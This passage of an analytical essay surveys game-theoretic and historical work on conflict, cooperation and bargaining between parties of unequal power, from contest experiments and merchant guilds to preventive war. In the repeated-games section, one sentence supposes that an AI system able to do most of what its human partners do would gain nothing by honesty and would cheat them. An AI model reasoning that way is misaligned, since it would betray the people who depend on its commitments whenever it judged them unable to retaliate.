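Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested the model in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, using 24 experimental sessions with 279 people. Two players each divided an endowment between production and fighting, and the contest success function then divided their total output between them. Abbink's survey of this research, *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*, describes twelve versions of the game. The endowments ranged from equal to very unequal, *m* was 1 or 4, and players either kept the same partner or changed partners each round.

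Players fought more when decisiveness was high, as the model predicts. The poorer player tended to catch up in the versions where the model predicted it, and failed to where the model predicted that the richer player would keep or extend the lead. Both players usually fought somewhat less than predicted. In particular, poor players seldom put everything into fighting when that was their best choice. This is weak evidence of restraint, because a player whose best choice is to put in everything can only err by putting in less. Durham and colleagues also found that players with a fixed partner moved further from the prediction, towards cooperation, which suggests that some pairs were learning to trust each other.

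In an experiment by Carter and Anderton, which Abbink also describes, a defender first chose how much to spend on fortifications, and an attacker then chose how much to spend on seizing the defender's goods. Suppose the defender has 100 units and a unit of attack is a quarter as effective as a unit of defence. If the defender spends 20 on fortifications, the first unit of attack would capture only about 1 unit of goods, so the attacker gains nothing by attacking. If attack and defence were equally effective, the defender would have to spend 50 to get the same protection. The model predicts no attacks when attack is ineffective enough, and a sudden change to all-out attack once the effectiveness of attack passes a threshold. More than half of the players' choices matched the predictions exactly, rising to over two thirds in the final rounds.

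Wealth may also reduce the will to fight. In *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict* (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2019), groups of three students competed for a prize of 180 tokens. The standard model predicts a bid of 40 whatever the budget. Bids averaged 46 with a budget of 90 tokens, 70 with a budget of 180, and 46 with a budget of 540. Players with the middle budget also bid less when they received an extra payment they could not spend on the contest, so the prize probably mattered less to people who already had plenty. But everyone in a session had the same budget, so the experiment did not test how a rich player treats a poor one.

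The players were students competing for modest sums, and they all knew the rule that turned effort into success. The results support the logic of the paradox of power, but they are much weaker evidence about how often real wars have the low decisiveness that the paradox requires.

### Peace, submission, insurgency and war

The contest success function above has an awkward implication. If one side spends nothing, the other can take everything with the smallest possible effort. Neither side would therefore ever disarm, and the weaker side would never give in, although both things happen. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed a function that depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio:

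*p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(F2 − F1)))*

Here *k* measures how much a lead in effort matters. When *k* is 0.04, a lead of 25 units gives a 73 percent chance of winning and a lead of 100 gives 98 percent. A side that spends nothing keeps some chance, or some share of the prize. Hirshleifer thought this realistic where there are places to hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted, while the ratio form suits open battlefields. A weakness of the difference form is that a lead of 100 soldiers has the same effect between armies of thousands as against an undefended village.

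Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, solved this model for two sides that value the prize differently. There is always exactly one equilibrium, and it takes one of four forms. The examples in the table use *k* = 0.04.

| Value of winning to the stronger side | Value of winning to the weaker side | Outcome | What the two sides do |
|---|---|---|---|
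| 100 | 100 | **Peace** | Neither spends anything |
| 400 | 100 | **Submission** | The stronger spends 66 and the weaker nothing |
| 400 | 150 | **Insurgency** | The stronger spends 79; the weaker does nothing 81 percent of the time and otherwise attacks with 112 |
| 150 | 150 | **War** | Both vary their effort unpredictably |

Peace holds only if winning is worth no more than 100 units of effort to either side. An extra unit of effort raises a side's chance of victory most when the two efforts are equal, and then by one percentage point. If winning is worth 100 units or less, that increase is never worth more than the extra unit of effort.

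Submission occurs when the stronger side cares enough to arm but the weaker side would be worse off if it armed in response. In Hirshleifer's example (second row), the weaker side keeps a 6.7 percent chance of success and risks nothing. This outcome looks calm from outside, but the weaker side gets only about 7 of a prize it values at 100.

The weaker side stops submitting if the prize becomes worth 150 to it. The stronger side cannot maintain a force large enough to make every attack hopeless, so the weaker side usually does nothing and sometimes attacks with more than the stronger side has in place. This insurgency reduces the stronger side's average gain from 307 to about 249. The prize would have to be worth about 650 to the stronger side to make the weaker side submit again. When the prize's values to the two sides are closer together and both exceed 100, neither side can settle on a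 fixed level of effort, and they go to war.

In this model, the stronger side is the one that values the prize more, after adjusting for ability and cost. Fighting twice as effectively, fighting at half the cost, and valuing the prize twice as much all have the same effect on the type of outcome. A less capable party can therefore be hard to subdue because it cares more about the prize, as Vietnam did in Womack's account.

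Ewerhart uses this model to trace the effects of new technology. Cheaper weapons for the weaker side can turn submission into insurgency. He gives the North American fur trade as a possible example, because it made firearms affordable to native peoples from the early seventeenth century. A large advance by one side can turn war into submission, as people often say the atomic bomb did in 1945. Ewerhart found it much harder to think of a case in which better weapons led both sides to stop fighting and leave each other alone. He did not test the model on data, so his examples only illustrate it.

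### When inequality makes conflict worse

In the simplest contest models, fighting is heaviest between equals, because a side that is clearly behind has little reason to try. Mehlum and Moene (2016), in *Unequal power and the dynamics of rivalry*, reach a different conclusion for rivals who fight repeatedly. In their model, the winner of each round becomes the incumbent, perhaps by taking over the government, and can mount the same effort with fewer resources in the next round. This discourages the challenger, but it also makes victory more valuable to both sides, because it brings an advantage in later fights as well as the immediate prize.

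Suppose winning brings 100 each round and both sides value the next round at 80 percent of the present one. If incumbents have no advantage, the two sides together spend 50 a round on fighting. If an incumbent can fight at a third of the challenger's cost, winning is worth 167 and joint spending rises to 62.5, even though the incumbent wins three rounds out of four. If the incumbent can fight at a twentieth of the challenger's cost, joint spending drops to 33 because the challenger has almost given up. In this example, moderate inequality leads to more fighting than equality does, and extreme inequality leads to less.

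The struggle is most wasteful when a strong incumbent faces a challenger who would be even stronger once in power. Mehlum and Moene suggest this helps explain the long struggle over apartheid in South Africa. The government had a ruthless security apparatus, but both sides knew that the white minority would never return to power once it lost. Outsiders who promise to keep the winner of a civil war in power may likewise give both sides more reason to fight now.

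Inequality can also make the stronger side less willing to accept a peaceful procedure. In *When parity promotes peace*, Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013) let two players avoid a costly contest by flipping a fair coin for the prize. In their model, players of similar strength agree to the coin flip, but a much stronger player prefers to fight because the flip would give away most of its advantage. In the experiment, the coin flip prevented some conflicts between similar players and, contrary to the model's prediction, some between very unequal ones. Another version of the paper, *Parity Promotes Peace*, assumes that the players can commit to accepting the result, so it does not address how to enforce a lottery against a much stronger party.

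### The record of wars between states

These models disagree about whether equal or unequal rivals fight more. The political scientist Stuart Bremer studied this question in *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), using every pair of states in every year from 1816 to 1965, about 200,000 observations. He found that wars were less likely to begin when one state was overwhelmingly stronger, but several other conditions mattered more, including whether the two states were neighbours and whether they were allies. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found a similar effect of unequal power in *The Kantian Peace* (1999), which covered lesser military disputes as well as wars between 1885 and 1992.

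This evidence favours preponderance over parity, but it shows little about how the weaker side fared. A count of wars cannot distinguish between the outcomes Ewerhart calls peace and submission. Germany annexed Austria in 1938 without a war, and if Melos had agreed to pay tribute, that year would also have counted as peaceful. Robert Powell argued in *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) that the absence of war may also depend less on the balance of power than on whether each side already has roughly what it could win by fighting. A very unequal pair could then be peaceful because the stronger state took what it wanted long ago.

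Weaker sides win wars more often than their resources would suggest. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side had far more people and soldiers, and found that the weaker side won about 29 percent. Its success rate rose from 12 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 55 percent after 1950. Arreguín-Toft attributed much of this to strategy. The weaker side won 64 percent of wars when the two sides fought in opposite ways, as when guerrillas avoided an army built for pitched battles, but only 23 percent when both fought the same way.

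Other scholars explain the pattern differently. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson studied 286 insurgencies and argued that modern armies do worse because they depend on vehicles. Soldiers who no longer live off the land have less contact with local people, which makes it harder to tell insurgents from civilians. In *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007), Patricia Sullivan pointed to the stronger side's aims. Strong sides usually succeed when they can seize what they want, such as territory, and fail more often when they need the other side to change its behaviour. On her account, past victories by weaker sides offer the least reassurance to a party whose land is all the stronger side wants.

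The 29 percent figure also covers only wars that took place. A weak state that expects to be crushed will often give in, and a strong state that expects a long insurgency may stay away. The weaker side in the remaining wars therefore disproportionately had some reason for hope, such as difficult terrain or a powerful ally. North Vietnam, for example, had Soviet and Chinese weapons, so describing it as a small country that defeated a superpower leaves out much of its military strength. Because of this selection, we can't infer that a weak party chosen at random would have a 29 percent chance of winning if it resisted.

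### Gaps larger than any between human groups

In all these wars, both sides were human. An occupying army might have a hundred times as much money as the guerrillas, but its soldiers still had to sleep, could not see through a forest canopy and were no better than their opponents at guessing what someone would do next. Its government also had to answer to people who were tired of the war. The laboratory evidence is limited in the same way, because the rich and poor players differed only in what the experimenter gave them.

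A version of the ratio form that Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe extends the models to larger gaps by making one side's effort more effective. Suppose both sides have 50 units of resources and *m* is 1. If each unit of the stronger side's effort is as effective as 100 of the weaker side's, the weaker side will spend 45 of its 50 units on fighting and get about 4.5 units of goods. If each unit is as effective as 10,000, the weaker side will spend almost everything on fighting and get half a unit. The weaker side still fights much harder, but it no longer gains much by doing so.

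In the difference form, the weaker side usually submits when the stronger side's advantage is very large and the prize is still worth taking. Ewerhart shows that the weaker side's expected gain falls towards zero if the result also becomes more predictable. All these calculations assume that the weaker side has resources the stronger side cannot reach before the contest begins. If the stronger side already controls its food, power or weapons, the weaker side may have nothing to fight with.

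## Repeated dealings when one side can barely punish

Neighbours, trading partners and rulers usually deal with one another many times. A party that would lose any fight may still be able to make cheating unprofitable if the stronger party wants what the weaker one can offer in future years.

### The folk theorem

When players expect to repeat the prisoner's dilemma, each can stay silent until the other testifies, then testify in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy the grim trigger. It deters betrayal only if the players care enough about later rounds.

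The discount factor, *δ*, measures this. A factor of 0.9 can mean that a player values a payoff of 10 in the next round as much as 9 now, or that there is a 90 percent chance of another round. The two readings are equivalent, as John Nash pointed out in comments on an early experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

The folk theorem, which game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone had published it, generalises the grim trigger. According to the theorem, if the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can sustain any average payoffs the game allows, provided each player gets more than its minmax payoff. This is the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible. In Turocy and von Stengel's version of the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because the worst the other player can do is testify, and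 the best reply is to testify too.

Parties with very unequal power have very unequal minmax payoffs. Suppose that cooperation produces 12 units a round. The stronger party can get 5.5 whatever the weaker one does, and it can hold the weaker one to 0.5. If both are patient enough, they can sustain any division that gives the stronger party more than 5.5 and less than 11.5. An equal split, with 6 each, is near the bottom of that range. The theorem does not predict which division they will reach, and permanent mistrust is also an equilibrium.

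### How patient the stronger party has to be

Let *R* be what the stronger party gets in each round of cooperation, *T* what it gets in a round when it cheats, and *P* what it gets in each round after the weaker party has broken off relations. If it keeps its word for ever, its payoffs add up to *R/(1 − δ)*. If it cheats now, they add up to *T + δP/(1 − δ)*. Keeping its word is at least as good when *R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP*, which rearranges to

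*δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)*

Suppose the parties split the 12 units equally, so *R* is 6, and that cheating brings the stronger party 10. The last column of the table treats *δ* as the chance of another round.

| Stronger party's payoff after the relation ends (*P*) | Lowest discount factor at which it keeps its word | Average length of such a relation, in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.5 | 2 |
| **4** | 0.67 | 3 |
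| **5.5** | 0.89 | 9 |
| **5.9** | 0.98 | 41 |
| **6 or more** | None | No length is enough |

A party that can do almost as well alone benefits from honesty only if it expects the relationship to last a very long time. Once *P* reaches 6, no amount of patience makes honesty worthwhile, because the party loses nothing when the relationship ends. The same reasoning applies to a firm with many other suppliers, or to an AI system that can already do most of what its human trading partners do.

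The weaker party can try to change the other numbers. It might hand over its goods in small instalments, so that the stronger party never has much to steal. If this cuts *T* from 10 to 6.5, the threshold at *P* = 5.5 drops from 0.89 to 0.5. The weaker party could instead accept worse terms. If it takes only 3 of the 12 units and leaves the stronger party 9, the threshold drops to 0.22. This makes the deal much safer for the weaker party but halves its share.

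### Experiments with unequal gains

Bland, Bochet and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality*, tested this reasoning on 770 students. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma in which a die roll decided whether there would be another round. A player who defected on a cooperator got 10, and two defectors got 3 each. Mutual cooperation gave both players 9, both 6, or one 9 and the other 6. The formula gives a threshold of 0.14 for a player who gets 9 from cooperation and 0.57 for one who gets 6. Since cooperation needs both players, the pair's threshold is that of the player who gains less.

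| Payoffs from mutual cooperation | Threshold for the pair | Cooperation in the first round, 10% chance of another round | Cooperation in the first round, 80% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **9 and 9** | 0.14 | 40% | 70% |
| **9 and 6** | 0.57 | 12% | 32% |
| **6 and 6** | 0.57 | 11% | 34% |

Players in unequal pairs cooperated about as often as those in pairs where both got 6. Cooperation therefore seems to have depended heavily on the worse-paid player's weaker incentive and little on resentment of the inequality. Even with an 80 percent chance of another round, an estimated 43 percent of the better-paid players in unequal pairs always defected. They had a lot to gain from cooperation, but many probably expected their partners to defect.

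Some players did care about fairness. Players who had given up more money in an earlier task to share equally with a stranger were generally more likely to cooperate.

A breakdown left both players with 3, so each could punish the other equally hard. The experiment supports the formula, but no player in it could do nearly as well alone.

### Why merchants needed a guild

A party whose departure would hardly matter can try to persuade others to leave too. Medieval merchants trading abroad were in this position. A foreign ruler could seize their goods or let a mob do it, and their own towns were usually too far away to send soldiers. This also hurt rulers. In 1283 King Edward I of England complained that poor protection was keeping foreign merchants away, to the harm of the whole kingdom.

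In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (1994), Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued that merchant guilds made rulers' promises credible. Greif later presented the model and evidence again in a book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

In an example with invented numbers, a thousand merchants bring a city trade worth 1,000,000 florins a year. The ruler collects 10 percent of the trade's value in tax and spends 4 percent of its value on protecting the merchants, which leaves a yearly profit of 60,000 florins. The ruler cares half as much about each year as about the one before, so losing a florin every year from next year on is as bad as losing one florin today.

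Refusing to protect one merchant saves the ruler 40 florins. If that merchant never comes back, others take over almost all of the business, so total trade falls by only 1 florin and the ruler loses 0.06 florins a year. If nine of the merchant's friends leave as well, trade falls by 100 florins and the ruler loses 6 a year, so refusing protection is still profitable.

Merchants are harder to replace when there are fewer of them. If 500 merchants brought trade worth 750,000 florins, losing one would cost the ruler about 60 florins a year, the same amount the ruler would save by cheating. Individual boycotts can therefore protect 500 merchants in this city, but not 1,000.

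Greif and his co-authors proved a more general result for merchants who are each a negligible part of the total. Once trade has grown to its most valuable size, the ruler will not be honest, however patient he is, if only the victims of an abuse leave. The same is true if their friends leave too, provided the number who hear of an abuse is proportional to the number of victims.

A guild can call on every merchant to stay away. Suppose the guild has a one in a thousand chance of discovering that the ruler has cheated a single merchant, and that this chance rises in proportion to the number cheated. A complete embargo would cost the ruler 60,000 florins a year, so cheating one merchant has an expected cost of 60 florins, which is more than the 40 it saves. In general, the ruler stays honest if *δ* is at least the rate spent on protection divided by the tax rate, or 0.4 here. This is the threshold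 from the earlier formula with *P* equal to zero, because a ruler under a complete embargo earns nothing from trade.

### Keeping the embargo from leaking

An embargo makes each remaining merchant more valuable to the ruler, who can therefore credibly offer good terms to anyone who breaks it. In the example, the ruler could credibly promise protection to 500 embargo breakers. The embargo would then cost the ruler only 15,000 florins a year. This would reduce the expected cost of cheating one merchant to 15 florins, making cheating profitable again.

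A guild therefore had to control its own members. Many guilds had valuable privileges in their home town, such as the sole right to sell retail, and a member who broke an embargo could lose them. Flemish regulations of 1240 barred anyone who defied the guild's decisions from selling or lodging with the other merchants.

Bruges, in Flanders, treated German merchants better as they became better organised. In 1280, after repeated abuses, the Germans and most of the other foreign merchants moved their trade to another town. Two years later Bruges agreed to new terms, which it honoured for the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but not for the Germans, whose local association had no power over merchants in Germany. In 1284 several German towns imposed an embargo on Norway after Norwegians plundered a German ship. Merchants from Bremen refused to take part, and the other towns shut them out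 of all the German trading stations abroad. The Germans had learned to discipline one another, and from 1307 to 1309 they imposed an embargo on Bruges without help from other foreigners. This time Bruges respected the agreement, and Flemish trade grew for the next fifty years.

In 1358 the Hansa, by then a formal league of German towns, imposed another embargo. As the model predicts, Bruges tried to break it by offering privileges to Cologne. Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

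Embargoes did not always bring traders lasting safety. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders, and Genoa declared an embargo. Four years later his ambassadors promised compensation and good treatment. The Genoese returned, but robbers killed many of them and took goods worth 200,000 lire. A united boycott can make a ruler want to keep a promise, but it does not help if the ruler is short-sighted or cannot control his subjects.

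Economists disagree about which feature made the guilds effective. Harbord and von der Fehr (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, argue that the guilds needed to restrict their membership but did not need to force members to obey an embargo. Guilds may also have existed mainly to keep out competitors. Greif objects that many powerful rulers helped foreign merchants organise, which they would have had little reason to do if that were the guilds' main purpose, and that trade grew afterwards. This objection is not decisive, because a ruler might have supported a monopoly in return for a share of its profits. Greif himself describes how the Hansa later crushed rival traders.

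If he is right about the early guilds, a stronger party can gain by helping weaker ones organise against it, because they will then trust it enough to trade. But this depended on the ruler needing merchants as a group, even though any one of them was replaceable. If the ruler could have earned as much without foreign trade, *P* would have been as high as *R*, and even the best-organised guild would have had nothing to threaten the ruler with.

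### Sanctions and partner choice in nature

Some plants enforce cooperation without any organisation or planning. Soybeans and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in small root swellings known as nodules. The plant feeds the rhizobia, and they turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, a process called nitrogen fixation. Fixation takes energy that the bacteria could otherwise use to reproduce. Because several strains usually share one plant, a strain that fixes no nitrogen can still benefit from the nitrogen the others fix.

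In 2003 the biologist Toby Kiers and colleagues forced rhizobia to "cheat" by replacing the air around them with an argon-oxygen mixture containing almost no nitrogen. They did this to whole plants, to one half of a root system, and to single nodules. The idle bacteria's reproductive success fell by about half, whereas natural selection should favour them if plants treat all nodules alike. Within two days the idle nodules had become less permeable to oxygen, so the plants were probably cutting off the supply. The bacteria still had enough nitrogen for their own growth, so the treatment itself was unlikely to be starving them.

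In *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, West, Kiers and colleagues show in a model that a plant benefits from punishing bacteria that do less for it by giving them less in return. This matters because a threat to punish may not be credible if carrying it out would harm the punisher, as with nuclear retaliation.

In a later experiment, Kiers (2006) let rhizobia fix nitrogen at 1 to 100 percent of their normal rate, and found that those that fixed less also reproduced less. The plants imposed harsher sanctions when they received nitrate, a form of nitrogen they can use directly, and so needed the bacteria less. This looks like a biological example of a stronger party becoming less tolerant as it becomes less dependent.

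Sanctions are not universal or completely effective. *Stabilizing mechanisms in a legume-rhizobium mutualism* (2009) found no sign of them in another legume, which seemed instead to recognise good partners before letting them settle, a mechanism biologists call partner choice. Cheating strains also survive in soils where legumes grow. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* suggests that some may escape sanctions by sharing a nodule with bacteria that fix more nitrogen. Such sharing is common in wild lupines.

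In all these cases the plant, which controls the supplies, disciplines the bacteria. Bacteria sealed in a nodule cannot discipline the plant or move to a better one. A weaker party is more likely to benefit from choosing its partners than from punishing them, but only if it can leave and several stronger parties want its business. For example, around 1050 the ruler of Sicily doubled the tariff on a group of Jewish merchants. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and within a year he had withdrawn the increase.

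### Extortion in a repeated game

Even when repetition makes cooperation last, one side may take most of the benefit. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) describes simple strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that force an opponent to accept an unfair share. Many theorists had previously assumed that no such strategies existed.

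They derived most of their results for prisoner's dilemmas in general. In their numerical examples, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An extortioner looks only at the previous round and cooperates with a fixed probability after each of its four possible outcomes. For example, it might cooperate with the following probabilities.

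| Outcome of the previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 11/13 |
| **Only the extortioner cooperated** | 1/2 |
| **Only the other player cooperated** | 7/26 |
| **Both defected** | 0 |

With these numbers, the extortioner's average gain over the mutual defection payoff of 1 is three times the other player's, whatever the other player does. The other player does best by always cooperating, which gives them 1.91 a round and the extortioner 3.73. Under mutual cooperation, both players would get 3 a round. Remembering more of the past rounds would not help the other player.

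The extortioner can demand more than three times the other player's gain, but not everything. As the demand rises, the other player's best payoff falls towards 1, the payoff from always defecting, so the reason to cooperate disappears.

Both players face the same payoffs, so the extortioner's advantage comes from choosing a strategy and sticking to it while the other player adapts. A victim who understands this can refuse to cooperate, which lowers the victim's payoff by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusal may persuade an extortioner who is paying attention, but not one who has fixed the strategy and, in their phrase, "gone to lunch". Refusal is also a weaker threat against a party that can do nearly as well alone.

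Extortion is less successful in evolving populations, where extortioners also meet each other. If each of two players insists on three times the other's gain, neither can gain anything, and both end up with a payoff of 1. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) adds that extortioners could do better by recognising one another, but only until their opponents evolved ways to defeat the recognition. Related strategies that forgive defection tend to win in all but the smallest populations. This does little to help weaker parties that face a single stronger one, because the stronger party never meets another extortioner.

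### How unequal conventions develop

Unfair terms can also become customary without anyone planning them. Philosophers and economists study this with a bargaining game in which two people divide 10 units and each can demand 4, 5 or 6. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both get what they demanded. Otherwise each gets a disagreement payoff.

In simulations where everyone belongs to one group and learns from experience, people usually end up asking for 5 out of 10. Someone who always asks for 6 does badly when they meet another person who does the same. When people belong to visible groups, such as men and women, members of one group can end up always asking the other group for 6 and getting it. No member of the disadvantaged group gains by being the only one to ask for 5, because the two demands would then add up to 11.

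*Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration* (Bruner and O'Connor, 2016) studies bargaining between two groups when one is more powerful. Its example is joint research by professors and graduate students, who have to divide the work and the credit. O'Connor explains in *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?* that they modelled power in three ways. The powerful group might lose less if bargaining failed, have more income from elsewhere, or have a better alternative to bargaining. Each advantage improved the powerful group's prospects under the conventions that developed.

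The more powerful do not have to threaten anyone to get better terms. *Power by Association* (LaCroix and O'Connor 2021) gives the example of a person whose last four partners asked for 6, 6, 6 and 5. Asking for 4 would have brought this person 16 units in total. Asking for 5 would have succeeded only once, so the total would have depended on the disagreement payoff, which is what the person receives when a demand fails. The total would have been 5 with a disagreement payoff of 0 and 17 with a payoff of 4, so the person learns to ask for 4 in the first case and 5 in the second. When the person asks for 5, partners learn that asking for 6 often fails, and begin to ask for less.

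They also simulated two groups of five and found that giving one person a higher disagreement payoff made it more likely that everyone in that person's group would end up asking for 6. People in the other group learned to be careful with the powerful member and treated the rest of the group the same way. A convention can also leave a powerful person in the disadvantaged group with less than a weaker partner. The simulated learners are very simple, so the results show how such customs could arise, not how much real inequality arose this way.

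O'Connor thinks these advantages can compound. A group that gets more from one bargain has more to fall back on in the next, which improves its chances.

Taking turns can break the pattern. A review of O'Connor's *The Origins of Unfairness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that two parties who repeatedly face the same problem could alternate who gets the better share. Alternating is less attractive when both gain from each specialising in one role, and the inequality may then keep growing. Bland and Bochet's team tested alternation by having players with payoffs of 9 and 6 swap roles every round. With an 80 percent chance of another round, cooperation rose from 32 to 50 percent, because the prospect of a turn in the better role gave both players a reason to continue. But the experimenters imposed the swap. Otherwise, the stronger party would have to agree to it, and a weaker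 party with nowhere else to go may keep cooperating without ever getting a turn.

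## Agreements when the balance of power is shifting

The merchant guilds could hold a ruler to his word only while he needed foreign trade. Agreements face a similar danger when one side is growing stronger, because of the commitment problem. Fearon identified this problem, along with private information, as a cause of war, and it can lead to war even when neither side has secrets.

Lake and Wan report in *Paradigm Shift* (2025) that the view of war as failed bargaining has displaced older theories in widely used textbooks. In most early models of this kind, war resulted from private information. Robert Powell objected in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that this explanation fits some wars badly. After a few years of civil war, each side usually knows what the other can do, yet the fighting often continues. Britain went to war in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted,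 because it was unwilling to let him have it.

### A two-period example

Suppose two sides divide one unit of goods in each of two periods. Either side can start a war, in which each side loses 0.1 units and the winner takes everything from then on. The declining side would win a war now with probability 0.9. A war now is therefore worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7 to the declining side and 0.1 to the rising side.

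By the second period, the declining side's chance of winning will have fallen to 0.3. The rising side could then expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war and would accept no less. The best peace it can credibly offer the declining side is all of the first unit and 0.4 of the second, which is worth 1.4, so the declining side attacks.

Both sides could do better than an immediate war. If the declining side received 1.8 in total, the rising side would have 0.2, twice what it expects from that war. But the rising side would have to accept 0.2 in the second period, when it could get 0.6 by fighting. It would be willing to promise this now, but the declining side would have good reason not to believe it.

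If the declining side's chance of winning falls only to 0.7, the rising side can expect just 0.2 from a later war. It can credibly leave the declining side 0.8 of the second unit, so peace is worth up to 1.8 to that side and can hold. The dividing line between peace and war is a fall to 0.6. A large gap in power does not by itself cause war here. If the declining side had a 0.3 chance in both periods, war would be worth only 0.5 to it, and the other side could easily offer that much.

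The figure of 1.8 is correct only if the rising side is as generous as it can credibly promise to be. In Fearon's model, the rising side makes the demands and leaves the declining side only what it would get by fighting. The declining side would then get 0.6 in the second period and 1.6 in total, so it would attack even if its chance of winning were falling only to 0.7.

In this kind of preventive war, the declining side fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be attacked. Fearon gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have gained great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil, without invading it.

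Germany's leaders had a similar fear in 1914. Russia's army was growing, and a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive Balkan policy, which Austrian and German leaders thought would threaten Austria-Hungary's stability. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear did not cause the war by itself but made German leaders more willing to gamble that Russia was bluffing. The political scientist Levy adds that German leaders insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, which shows that a state can want a preventive war and still try to make its opponent look like the aggressor.

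### Powell's general condition

Powell considers any two parties that divide a continuing flow of benefits and cannot bind themselves to future shares. Each can use force to secure some of the flow, but force destroys part of it. Let *M1* be what the rising side can secure by force, *M2* what the declining side can secure, and *B* the value of everything they have to divide, now and later. Fighting is unavoidable if, at some point,

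*δM1(t + 1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)]*

where *t* is the present period and *δ* is the discount factor. The left side is the increase in what the rising side can get by force. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what both sides together save by not fighting. War follows when power shifts by more in one period than peace is worth.

In the example, neither side discounts the future, so *δ* is 1. The bargaining surplus is 2 − (0.1 + 1.7) = 0.2. If the declining side's chance falls to 0.3, what the rising side can get by force increases from 0.1 to 0.6, a shift of 0.5, which is more than the surplus. If the chance falls only to 0.7, the shift is 0.1, which is less than the surplus.

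Powell wanted "commitment problem" to mean something more specific than any war between parties who cannot trust each other. He argues that a single condition explains three situations that Fearon had treated separately. The simplest is preventive war, in which one side's economy or army is growing.

Pre-emptive war can break out even when neither side is growing stronger. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help, because a dead man cannot retaliate. Powell points out that a party that talks instead of shooting suddenly shifts power against itself, because it gives its opponent the chance to shoot first.

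Suppose two sides are dividing one unit, war costs each 0.1, and whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.65. Each then needs at least 0.55 to hold back, and the total of 1.1 is more than there is to divide. If striking first raised the chance of winning only to 0.55, each would need 0.45, and they could agree. Fearon doubts that any real first-strike advantage has been large enough to rule out every agreement. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but they had been at peace until then with the same weapons. He thinks such advantages mostly make war more likely by leaving fewer agreements that both sides would keep.

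Powell also applies the condition to disputes over things that are themselves sources of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because its leaders believed he would use the islands to press for more. The two countries then fought a costly war that both had wanted to avoid.

Fearon later found that such disputes need not end in war. If each small piece of land changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the stronger side can take one piece after another, each time leaving the other side just willing to give way. War becomes a danger when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds sharply. Powell calculated that if war destroys a fifth of the benefits, the pass must change the odds by at least 25 percentage points before it can lead to war, assuming that both sides are patient and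 the side making concessions has all the bargaining power. If the side making demands has the bargaining power, a much smaller change can be enough. Even when there is no war, the weaker side could lose a great deal of land without ever having a good moment to resist.

Powell also describes a cause of war that requires no shift in power. Deterrence uses resources every year, while a successful war could end the expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that if the United States had to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely, the cost might "drive us to war" or to dictatorship. In Powell's model, at least one side prefers to attack if the two together spend a quarter of their resources on deterrence and war would destroy only a fifth.

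### How much speed matters

Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, shows that slow but persistent shifts in power can also cause war, sometimes after a delay. Powell's condition suggests otherwise because it compares one period with the next.

For example, suppose the parties divide one unit in every period forever, and war destroys a fifth of all later benefits. The declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.9 to 0.3, either at once or in three equal steps. None of the three steps is large enough to meet Powell's condition.

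| Value of the next period relative to this one | Fall in one step | Fall in three steps |
|---|---|---|
| **60 percent** | War | Peace is possible |
| **90 percent** | War | War |

Slowing the shift in power helps most when the declining side cares mainly about the near future, because a patient side gives more weight to the poor terms it will have to accept permanently after the first few years.

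Whether a shift in power leads to war also depends on its source. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises an article he wrote with Alexandre Debs. They argue that economic growth seldom changes the balance of power quickly, and that most large, rapid shifts come from decisions to arm. A state has good reason not to arm if a rival would see the decision and respond with a preventive war, so war requires some uncertainty about what the state is doing. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* contrasts the rapid growth of Japan and West Germany in the 1980s, which the United States never considered a security threat, with an Iranian decision to build nuclear weapons. Iran's economy was not catching up with America's, but nuclear weapons would have protected it from an American invasion for the first time.

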